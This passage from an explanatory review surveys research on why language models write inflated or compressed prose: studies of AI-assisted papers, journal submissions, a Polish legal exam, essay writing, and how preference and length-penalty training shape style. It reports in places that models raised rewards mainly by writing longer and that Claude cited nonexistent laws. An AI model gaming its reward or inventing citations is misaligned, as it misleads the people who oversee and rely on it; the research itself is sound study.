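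Emptiness is hard to measure automatically. One measure that Shaib and colleagues list for density is propositional idea density, which estimates how many statements a text makes per word. A simple version counts the kinds of words that usually assert or connect something:

idea density = (verbs + adjectives + adverbs + prepositions + conjunctions) / words

The plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure has four such words out of nine, a density of 0.44. The jargon-filled version has nine out of 16, or 0.56, so it scores higher. The formula counts "hemodynamic", "systolic" and "diastolic" as three separate contributions, although all three refer to the same blood pressure.

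Measures of sentence structure were the best automatic predictors of the editors' verdicts, but in two statistical models they scored only 0.64 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Language models also did badly, with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelling between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while people labelled about a third.

### Complex writing and weaker papers

Researchers can compare wording and quality across far more texts when they measure quality by an outcome instead of by annotation. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) dating from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million come from arXiv (fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv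 (life sciences).

The team built a detector based on word frequencies to find papers written with AI help. They measured how often each word occurred in abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and measured the frequencies in the rewritten versions. They then compared later abstracts with both sets and counted a paper as AI-assisted if its abstract resembled the rewritten set closely enough.

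They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, reversing its sign so that a higher number means harder text. To judge quality, they checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

AI-assisted papers had more complex writing in all three collections. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared when the team replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, the share of present participial clauses, or the amount of promotional language.

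Publication by a fixed date is a crude measure of quality, since a preprint from May 2024 had only a few weeks to get through peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field. They also repeated the analysis with expert reviewers' scores as the measure of quality, using all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. More complex writing again went with higher quality in papers without signs of AI and with lower quality in AI-assisted ones.

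Their explanation is that polished academic prose used to be some evidence, though never proof, of careful research, because writing up a difficult result precisely took time and a command of the subject. A language model can give any paper the same polish with almost no effort, so polish loses its value as evidence.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose half of all papers report careful research, and that 80% of the careful papers and 20% of the careless ones have polished prose. A polished paper then has an 80% chance of being careful:

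P(careful | polished) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

If AI lets careless authors polish 80% of their papers as well, the chance that a polished paper is careful falls to 50%, and an editor learns nothing from polish. Making polish easier therefore removes the relationship but doesn't, on its own, reverse it. The relationship reverses only if careless papers are polished more often than careful ones. If 95% of careless papers were polished, the chance would be 0.8/1.75, or 46%.

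This could happen if authors with weaker papers let AI do more of the writing. Since AI text tends to be complex, complexity within the AI-assisted group would partly reflect how much of the paper the AI wrote. The argument is also about polish, but the Flesch score measures word and sentence length, and a clear, polished paper can score as easy to read.

The study has several other limits, most of which Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. The detector examines only abstracts, and it will miss authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Some papers in the "human" group may therefore come from people who used AI carefully, which would make AI assistance look worse than it is. The data end before reasoning models became available. Most importantly, authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in experience, deadlines or first language, so the study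 can't show that AI caused the weaker results.

Reviewers also see the prose when they judge the research, so a low score could mean that the contribution was thin or that the reviewer was tired of the style. The study concludes that complex AI language often disguises weak contributions, but the ICLR reviewers gave those papers lower scores. On average, then, they weren't fooled, though the papers may have taken them longer to review.

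### What happened to submissions at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study by editors at the management journal *Organization Science*. It analyses all 6,957 first submissions the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026, including papers that never became public. Unlike published papers, these show what authors sent in before selection and revision.

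Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text is AI-written on a scale from 0 to 1. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Reading ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021, and papers with heavily AI-generated writing account for nearly all of the decline. Gartenberg and colleagues describe this as falling writing quality, but reading ease measures only how hard a text is to read. The editors' decisions are better evidence about substance.

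Those decisions depended on how much AI the authors had used, according to figures Carrigan quotes in *Using LLMs to help you write papers*. The share of papers that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers was nearly 30 percentage points higher for papers with an AI score above 30% than for those below it. Only 3.2% of papers scoring 70% or more were invited to revise and resubmit, while papers with little AI were invited at over three times that rate. But papers scoring between 15% and 30% did slightly better than average, so a moderate amount of help didn't seem to hurt.

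WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal, so the rejections probably don't just reflect one journal's taste. But AI use was most common among newcomers to the field and teams at institutions in countries where English isn't the native language, and either group might have had more rejections even without AI.

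The figures also fit the suggestion that complexity partly reflects the amount of AI writing. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that papers with higher AI scores tended to be harder to read (a correlation of −0.4 between AI score and reading ease) and had more jargon and more nouns made from verbs and adjectives. But the AI-heavy papers also scored higher on specificity and contained less hedging. More specific wording could mean that a text contains more information, the opposite of what one would expect from padding. Less hedging is harder to interpret, because hedging is appropriate when the evidence is weak.

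### Good language and bad law

Publication and review scores measure a paper as a whole. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had experts give separate marks for substance and language. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a much smaller Polish model) on the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts.

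Candidates first answer 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%, while Claude ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. Candidates then have two hours to write a judgment on a fictional case. The models had a search system that supplied statutes and past rulings, whereas human candidates had to rely on what they knew.

The official jury marked the judgments out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. Up to 30 of the substance points were for finding and applying the right legal provisions. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the same criteria and the correct legal analysis.

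| Model | Jury: provisions (of 30) | Jury: all substance (of 90) | Jury: language (of 10) | Jury: total | GPT-4o: provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 28 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 28 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three failed. GPT-4.1 and Claude earned 70% of the marks for language but no more than a third of those for substance, and none for legal provisions. Claude cited articles of law that don't exist. GPT-4.1 decided a legal problem that wasn't in the case, but its judgment looked so much like a professional document that the jury at first thought it was legally sound.

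The marks show that correct, suitable language can hide bad reasoning, but they don't show that complicated language hid it. The jury found the individual sentences from GPT-4.1 and Claude fairly simple but had difficulty following the argument from one sentence to the next. Bielik's judgment was too condensed for the jury to understand, so it is a better example of compression than of polish.

GPT-4o was much more lenient than the jury. It gave each model 28 of the 30 points for provisions, while the jury gave none. Its language marks for the two stronger models were within a point of the jury's, so nearly all the disagreement was about substance. It also barely distinguished good from bad, with totals 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the jury.

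This was a single case, and the jury knew that the answers came from AI because legal restrictions prevented blind marking. That may have made them harsher, although the judges said the texts were so much worse than human work that knowing made no difference. The search system also supplied rulings that didn't fit the case, which may explain some of the failure. All three models are from 2025 or earlier, so the marks don't show how a current model would do.

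### Essays that take no side

A text can also avoid errors and still not answer the question. For the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 45 had to work without AI, while the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 used it lightly, generating less than 40% of their text, and 12 of them didn't use it at all. The rest relied on it heavily.

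The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 34% of heavy users' essays would have been. Light users' essays were close in overall content to those written without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

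The comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because people with access to AI chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay. The comparison also relies on another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the essays into for, against and neutral.

Neutrality isn't necessarily shallow, either. "It depends on how poor you are" may be a deeper answer to this question than yes or no. In the same study, heavy AI users also cited statistics and expert opinion more often than people without AI, who relied more on personal experience. These counts don't show whether the statistics were true or supported the point, but they do show that the essays contained more than elaborate wording.

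The researchers also tested whether AI changes what people say when it only edits their text, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." A version of Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which the new reason contradicts.

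Another example looks more like padding. A student had written that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future* but that companies were already testing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded the paragraph and added that their adoption "presents a complex dual potential." This presumably means the cars could do both good and harm, which tells the reader very little. The model had been told to elaborate, though, so the wording is partly due to the prompt.

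AI can also change which points a professional text makes. In the same study, the researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that each had one review written by a person and one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often and scalability 84% more often, while people commented more on clarity and relevance. Gartenberg and colleagues counted topic words in their journal's reviews and found that AI-generated ones focused more narrowly, with more on theory and less on data. Neither result means that AI reviewers make fewer points. But a reviewer can ask for better reproducibility in almost any machine-learning paper, while judging whether a paper's data support its claims requires understanding that paper.

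### When AI help adds content

The best evidence that AI can add substance comes from weaker writers. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 secondary-school students in Hong Kong who were learning English. In 2022, 44 of them wrote stories with early models such as GPT-2, which could supply only a sentence or a few at a time. The other 46 wrote feature articles between December 2022 and June 2023 with more capable models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The students highlighted every passage from AI. An English teacher and one of the researchers marked content, language and organisation separately, using the rubric of the city's school-leaving exam.

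The best 30 students in each group had similar marks, but further down the rankings, those with newer models often scored nearly twice as high. The lowest-ranked students gained most in content, then in organisation, and least in language. This suggests that the newer models did more than make the wording grander, since grander wording alone should have improved language the most.

The two groups wrote different kinds of text, which limits the comparison. A weak writer may find it easier to report on a topic than to invent a story. The students were also different people, and even the newer models are now several years old.

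In the study, essays with more AI text got lower marks in all three categories. They were also harder to read, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between the share of AI text and various readability scores. Weak writers tended to rely on AI the most, so this doesn't mean that AI lowered their marks. It could have improved their essays and still left them worse than their classmates'. Among the students with newer models, readability scores were about the same for strong, middling and weak essays, so a marker couldn't have used the scores to identify the essays with better content.

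AI rewriting can also pack the same content into less space. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 496 human-written articles and told it to keep the information but change the wording freely. The rewrites tended to be shorter, and their words were longer, rarer and more varied. If the model followed its instructions, the shorter rewrites contained more information per word than the originals, despite their more elaborate vocabulary.

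Cekini and colleagues estimated how much effort the rewrites take to read by training a program on eye-tracking records, which show how long people look at each word. It predicted more time per word for the rewrites but slightly less time in total. For example, if a rewrite has 10% fewer words and each takes 5% longer to read, the total time is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 of the original, a saving of 5.5%. By this measure, some complex wording saves reading time, but the times are predictions and don't show whether readers would have understood as much.

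"Information" also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with depth. Clark and colleagues discuss the theory that people spread information evenly through their sentences to avoid overloading a listener. Researchers in this field measure information as surprisal, which depends only on how predictable a word is from the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

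A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of information, or surprisal, and one with a probability of 1/1024 carries 10 bits. An unusual word therefore carries more information than the expected one even if both mean the same thing. In the rewritten articles, the words were more predictable, so surprisal per word fell, but the articles gave about the same content in fewer words, so content per word rose.

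*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* argues that people would express more ideas than language models in the same number of words. It bases this on the finding that human writers use a wider range of word sequences, and it assumes that identical sequences make identical claims and different sequences make different ones. The paper calls this assumption coarse. The assumption fails for padding, because the plain and inflated exercise sentences share almost no wording but make mostly the same claims.

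The finding doesn't conflict with the rewriting study, which compares one article with another. As with lexical diversity, a pattern across a large collection may not appear in any single text.

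## What in training pushes models towards complicated language?

Post-training seems to matter more than pretraining. When developers train a model on people's choices between answers, they can end up rewarding length, jargon and impressive vocabulary, which encourages padding. When they reward correct answers and penalize long ones, they encourage compression. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and outsiders can't check how well it applies to the models most people use.

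### Formal text in pretraining

The simplest explanation is that models imitate formal writing because they were trained on so much of it. Pretraining collections presumably contain a lot of news, encyclopedia articles and research papers, and much less casual conversation. A model could then sound like a journal article even when the user asks about a guitar.

ChatGPT's developers don't publish its pretraining text, so *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) tested indirectly whether the habit comes from pretraining. The paper identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 also used these words more than human authors did. If the habit came from pretraining, ChatGPT should use the words about as often as they appear in the kinds of text it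 probably learned from. But it used them far more often than writers of research abstracts, Wikipedia articles or news did.

Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English. This check is weaker because most of the samples had only about a million words each.

They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one only pretrained and one trained further for chat. They measured how unpredictable 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version. For the pretrained version, the two sets were about equally unpredictable (1.62 for the human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). For the chat version, ChatGPT's text was clearly more predictable (0.89, against 1.05 for the human text). Since the two versions share a design and pretraining, the difference probably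 comes from the later training. However, it could reflect any feature of ChatGPT's style, not just the 21 words.

This agrees with the translation test by Clark and colleagues, in which the text of the pretrained-only Olmo model hardly changed on the rare-sequence measures. Pretraining still matters, because post-training can more easily strengthen a style that the model already knows. Pretraining could also pass AI writing habits from one company's models to another's. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the pretraining text of recent models such as Llama and Mistral may include the output of other language models. In that case, comparing a model before and after post-training would underestimate how much of its style began in post-training, whether its own or another model's.

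### Longer answers, higher rewards

Researchers first documented the side effects of preference training by studying the length of models' answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using three sets of preference data: human comparisons of answers to general questions, votes on technical answers from StackExchange, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. The lengths below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

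| Preference data | Pairs where the longer answer won | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On general questions, the longer answer won only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores depended heavily on length. The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after training. For general questions, almost all the improvement in reward disappeared in this comparison, so the model had raised its scores mainly by writing more.

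Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The models they trained with this formula beat their starting versions in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets. Models trained with ordinary reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. LLM judges made these comparisons and may themselves have favoured longer answers. But that can't fully explain the wins, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% in conversations.

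The training records suggest why a slight preference for longer answers became so strong. For most pairs, the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores, so it had learned little about what made one better. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and this was also true of most of the confident predictions it got wrong. Length is much easier to detect than correctness or usefulness, so a reward model can come to rely on it even if the people who made the choices cared about something else.

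A longer answer may also contain more information, so these results aren't direct evidence of over-elaboration. But they trace the effect from people's choices through to the language model's behaviour, which studies of jargon have not yet done. The models studied are now old, and developers have known about the length problem for years.

### From a slight preference for jargon to a habit

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a similar problem with jargon and vagueness. Ordinary pairs of answers can't isolate these features, because an answer with more jargon may also be longer or more accurate. So they had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it with more jargon, and then rewrite that version in plain language. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made the pairs for testing vagueness in the same way.

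For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer counted as the human choice. Four reward models scored the same pairs. The results use two measures:

skew = pairs where the altered answer wins / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the reward model and the human majority disagree / all pairs

People chose the jargon-filled answer 20.9% of the time, while the reward models gave it the higher score 47.5% of the time. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people, was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. Random guessing would give about 50%, so when jargon was the main difference, the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance. Always picking the plainer answer would have disagreed with people on only about 21% of the jargon pairs. The vagueness result needs more caution because the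 researchers judged those pairs themselves.

The reward models favoured the vague answers about 61% of the time but were close to neutral about jargon, with a skew of 47.5%. On average, a neutral reward wouldn't push a language model towards jargon. But it also wouldn't discourage jargon, which people usually reject, and it would still reward jargon on the questions where the jargon-filled answer happened to score higher.

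To find out where these scores came from, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the preference data behind all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The team also used the rewritten pairs to measure how strongly five features (jargon, vagueness, length, list formatting and flattery) correlated with people's choices and with the reward models' choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, indicating mild dislike, and +0.36 for the reward models, indicating a clear preference.

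People chose jargon slightly more often than not in the training data but rejected it in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon is more noticeable when almost nothing else differs, whereas in ordinary data it comes mixed with other qualities. An expert's answer, for example, may contain technical terms and also be correct. A person chooses it because it is correct, but the training data record only the choice, not the reason. The reward model can then learn to reward the technical terms too, and it will still reward them when someone adds jargon without improving the answer.

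The next step can turn a small advantage into a habit even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose jargon is the only difference between two answers and people choose the jargon-filled one 54.4% of the time. By the formula for preference data given earlier, an accurate reward model would score it ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and its strength is called β. Clark and colleagues give a formula for the best possible result under such a penalty, which in general form is:

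odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in reward / β)

With β at 0.04, the standard setting in the length experiments, the exponent is about 4.4 and the odds rise 82-fold. A model that used the jargon-filled version 10% of the time before training would use it about 90% of the time afterwards. Real training may stop well short of this point, and jargon is never the only difference between answers. But the example shows that maximising a reward pushes the model towards whichever version scores higher, instead of matching the 54.4% rate at which people chose jargon.

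The rewritten pairs provide causal evidence that jargon and vagueness change a reward model's scores, as long as the rewriting changed little else. The evidence linking these effects to the training data is mainly correlational, although retraining the reward models on examples that penalise jargon brought their scores closer to people's judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with any of these reward models to test whether it would write more jargon.

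### Overused words and human feedback

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2, one with only pretraining and one post-trained to follow instructions. They gave each version the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had it continue them.

| Word | Pretrained version, uses per million words | Instruction-following version, uses per million words |
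|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |

The instruction-following version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. Some of the overused words are simple, such as "firstly", but much of the list is formal vocabulary that a writer could often replace with something plainer.

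Meta used direct preference optimization for Llama 3's preference training. This method trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. If preference training caused the overuse, the effect doesn't require a reward model.

But the instruction-following version had also been through other kinds of training, such as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Juzek and Ward thought preference training was the most likely cause because they knew of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. That reasoning now looks weaker. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and verifiable-reward training. Many of the habits that distinguish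 one model from another were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. Differences in lexical diversity grew during preference training, then shrank during verifiable-reward training. Qiu and colleagues measured how much models differ from one another, not which stage makes their prose more complex, but their results show that supervised fine-tuning can shape style.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer texts that contain the overused words. They had Llama write many 100-word abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs in which one abstract had many such words and the other had few. They left out any abstract containing "delve" or other notorious AI words. Most of the 400 participants were from Africa, since technology companies often recruit people in poorer countries to compare answers. The participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the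 time.

Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but the significance depends on a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although participants rated up to 20 pairs each. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but the reported figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference. In their 2024 experiment, 201 participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without such words, but that difference wasn't significant either.

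A preference this small is hard to detect, but if 52.4% is the true figure, the formula above gives an 11-fold rise in the odds. The preference may change as people learn to recognise AI writing. Participants chose the word-heavy abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer, but they haven't tested this.

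### When only the answer counts

In verifiable-reward training, no human reads the model's explanation, so its clarity doesn't affect the reward. Clark and colleagues suggest that this lets models drift away from ordinary language. Long responses also use up the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so training may favour wording that fits more into fewer tokens.

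To test the effect of such pressure, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. One description lists the event "mail", the person "he", the object "a book" and the recipient "the kids". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is shorter. Each sentence earned a reward:

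reward = (1 if correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

The length penalty, λ, ranged from zero to 0.1 per token. The model produced 16 sentences for each description, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose all 16 sentences are correct, and half contain "the book the professor wrote" while the other half contain "the book that the professor wrote". With a penalty of 0.03 points per word, the shorter sentences score 0.015 above the average and the longer ones 0.015 below it. The difference is tiny, but it favours the shorter version every time, and the training had 500 steps.

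Clark and colleagues ran this training 24 times with different penalties and random starting points. Half the runs included the term that holds the model near its starting point, with β set to 0.04, and half left it out. Without this term, under every length penalty, more than 98% of the correct sentences in the two trained constructions with an optional "that" omitted the word. People use both versions, depending on context. For example, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

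In runs with neither a length penalty nor the holding term, the share of shorter constructions ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random start. Rewarding correct answers left the wording to chance, and the length penalty pushed it towards shorter constructions.

The shift was more gradual with the holding term, as the odds formula predicts. If a model starts out equally likely to write the longer or shorter version of a sentence, and the shorter one saves one token, the best possible result is 56% short sentences at a penalty of 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1.

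The researchers also checked constructions that weren't in the training exercises:

| Longer version | Shorter version | Did training shift the model towards the shorter version? |
|---|---|---|
| was sure that the door was locked | was sure the door was locked | Yes |
| spoke slowly so that we could follow along | spoke slowly so we could follow along | Yes |
| the roof of the old house | the old house's roof | Only without the holding term |
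| all of the cookies | all the cookies | No, but the model already strongly favoured it |
| in order to catch the train | to catch the train | No |
| it was hit by a falling branch | a falling branch hit it | No |

The habit transferred easily to other uses of "that" but to only one of the four more distant constructions. The roof example is still relevant to the dense style of recent models, because it replaces a phrase that spells out a relation with a more compact noun phrase.

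This experiment is the clearest causal evidence that a training pressure can compress grammar, because within each half the runs differed systematically only in the length penalty. But the model was very small, the task was a grammar exercise, and the constructions were easy to understand in either version. The experiment didn't produce stacked nouns or baffling phrases such as "verified red". It also doesn't show that verifiable rewards cause compression on their own.

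The evidence from larger tasks is correlational. Signs of compression increase across the three Olmo versions, as one would expect if reasoning training encourages compression, but the versions differ in more than one training step.

### How a model can both pad and compress

Preference training should make answers longer and grander, while a length penalty should make them shorter. The same model can show both effects because developers use several kinds of training, and because padding and compression affect different parts of a text.

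Padding mostly affects word choice and how much the model includes. A rater may reward an answer for looking thorough or using expert vocabulary. Compression mostly affects the grammar that connects the words. A program that counts tokens gives a small bonus for leaving out "that" or turning a phrase into a string of nouns, but it doesn't penalize rare words. A model could therefore learn to write long answers with impressive vocabulary and still leave out the small words that make each sentence easy to follow. "Hemodynamic homeostasis", from the inflated exercise answer, is grander than the question requires and packs a whole clause into two words.

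The timing fits this explanation. Complaints about "delve" and "intricate" date from the ChatGPT-3.5 period, when human feedback was the best-known form of post-training. The compressed phrases that Clark and colleagues collected come from models released after verifiable-reward training became common. Clark and colleagues also note that human feedback tends to reward longer outputs, so it is unlikely to push models towards compression.

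But many other things changed between those generations of models. A stronger test would start with one pretrained model and vary the amount of preference training and the length penalty separately. If the explanation is right, more preference training should mainly increase padding, and a higher length penalty should mainly increase compression. Neither the reward-model study nor the length-penalty experiment included this test.

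### What outsiders can't see in closed models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a reward for one style can spread an unrelated habit. The company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

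OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. These words became more common as training went on, and their use grew by nearly the same proportion when the model had no instruction to be nerdy. OpenAI thinks that reusing a model's answers as examples for later training can reinforce such a habit. It found many uses of both words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used them even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

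This is only indirect evidence about over-elaboration, because mentioning goblins doesn't make a sentence complex. But a reward for sounding expert could spread jargon in the same way, including to conversations where nobody wants an expert tone. The evidence is also observational, since OpenAI traced the habit through existing training records and doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward.

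Even this kind of tracing is impossible for outside researchers, who would need to see the rewards, samples from different points in training, and the fine-tuning examples. For the leading closed models, they generally don't know what instructions the human raters received, how developers combined human preferences with checkable rewards, or whether developers penalized long responses. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 writes more plainly than Opus 5, but they couldn't see what Anthropic had changed in its training.

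## Why is complexity mistaken for creativity?

Readers without training in writing often rate AI stories as more creative than human ones, and LLM judges favour them even more strongly. Part of the reason may well be that AI stories tend to use more elaborate language, which readers and judges mistake for creativity. But the stories are also longer, more polished and more conventional, and the research so far doesn't fully separate the effects of these qualities.

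Psychologists usually define creative work as both new and suited to its purpose. Over-elaborate writing can seem creative because its rare words and odd word pairings are new in the narrow sense that few people have written them before. A program can easily count these, but it is much harder to automate judging whether a phrase suits the story or has a new idea behind it.

### How programs score creativity

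Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, used four measures of creativity. The simplest is n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words:

n-gram diversity = different n-grams / all n-grams

"The cat saw the cat" has three distinct words out of five, a diversity of 0.60, and three distinct word pairs out of four, a diversity of 0.75. For single words, this measure is the type-token ratio, so it has the same defect: it falls as a text gets longer.

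The other three measures need a number for how far apart two meanings are. A program called an embedding model turns each word or text into a list of numbers, which works like a direction in space, and similar meanings get similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles:

semantic distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Semantic diversity is a story's average distance from the other stories that people and models wrote from the same prompt. If most writers respond to the word "stamp" with stories about magic stamps, a story about a serial killer who stamps his victims should score high.

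Novelty starts from D, the average distance between the main words within a story, and compares it with the average for all the stories:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If the overall average is 0.60, a story with a D of 0.65 and one with a D of 0.55 both score 0.10. The second story uses words that are more closely related than usual, which few people would call novel.

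Surprise applies the same idea to consecutive sentences:

surprise = 2 × average of |D(sentence) − D(previous sentence)|

If three sentences have values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, the changes between them are 0.10 and 0.15. The average change is 0.125, and doubling it gives the story a score of 0.25. The formula compares only how scattered the words are within each sentence, not what the sentences are about, so a story could jump from a kitchen to the moon and score zero if the words in every sentence were equally scattered.

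None of the four measures checks whether a story makes sense. A list of random words with no repeats would get a perfect score for n-gram diversity.

### Sixty models and sixty people

In a study revised in May 2025, Ismayilzada and colleagues collected stories from 60 people in the UK, recruited through a website for paid research, and from 60 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to open models with a billion parameters. Each person and model was asked to write four stories, each at most five sentences long and containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions asked for unconventional uses of the words and ruled out the most obvious plot. The team removed stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences and analysed the remaining 431.

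The models' stories were longer and used more distinct words and more complex sentences. The human stories scored higher on all four creativity measures, although for one set of words the difference in novelty could have been due to chance. The models also repeated one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

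Three groups then rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5 and guessed who had written each one. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, who rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. The LLM judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Judges | Human stories | AI stories | Difference | Correct guesses about the author |
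|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 1.25 in favour of people | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 1.19 in favour of AI | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 1.85 in favour of AI | 71% |

The team ran a regression to find out what each group was responding to. A regression estimates how strongly each measure is linked to the ratings when the other measures stay the same. A minus sign means that higher scores on that measure went with lower ratings, and an asterisk marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

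| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| N-gram diversity | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Novelty | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
| Surprise | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |
| Sentence complexity | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |

The number of different words was the best predictor of higher ratings from non-experts and LLM judges, but it hardly mattered to the experts. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complexity creates an illusion of creativity for untrained readers.

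### Complexity, length or authorship?

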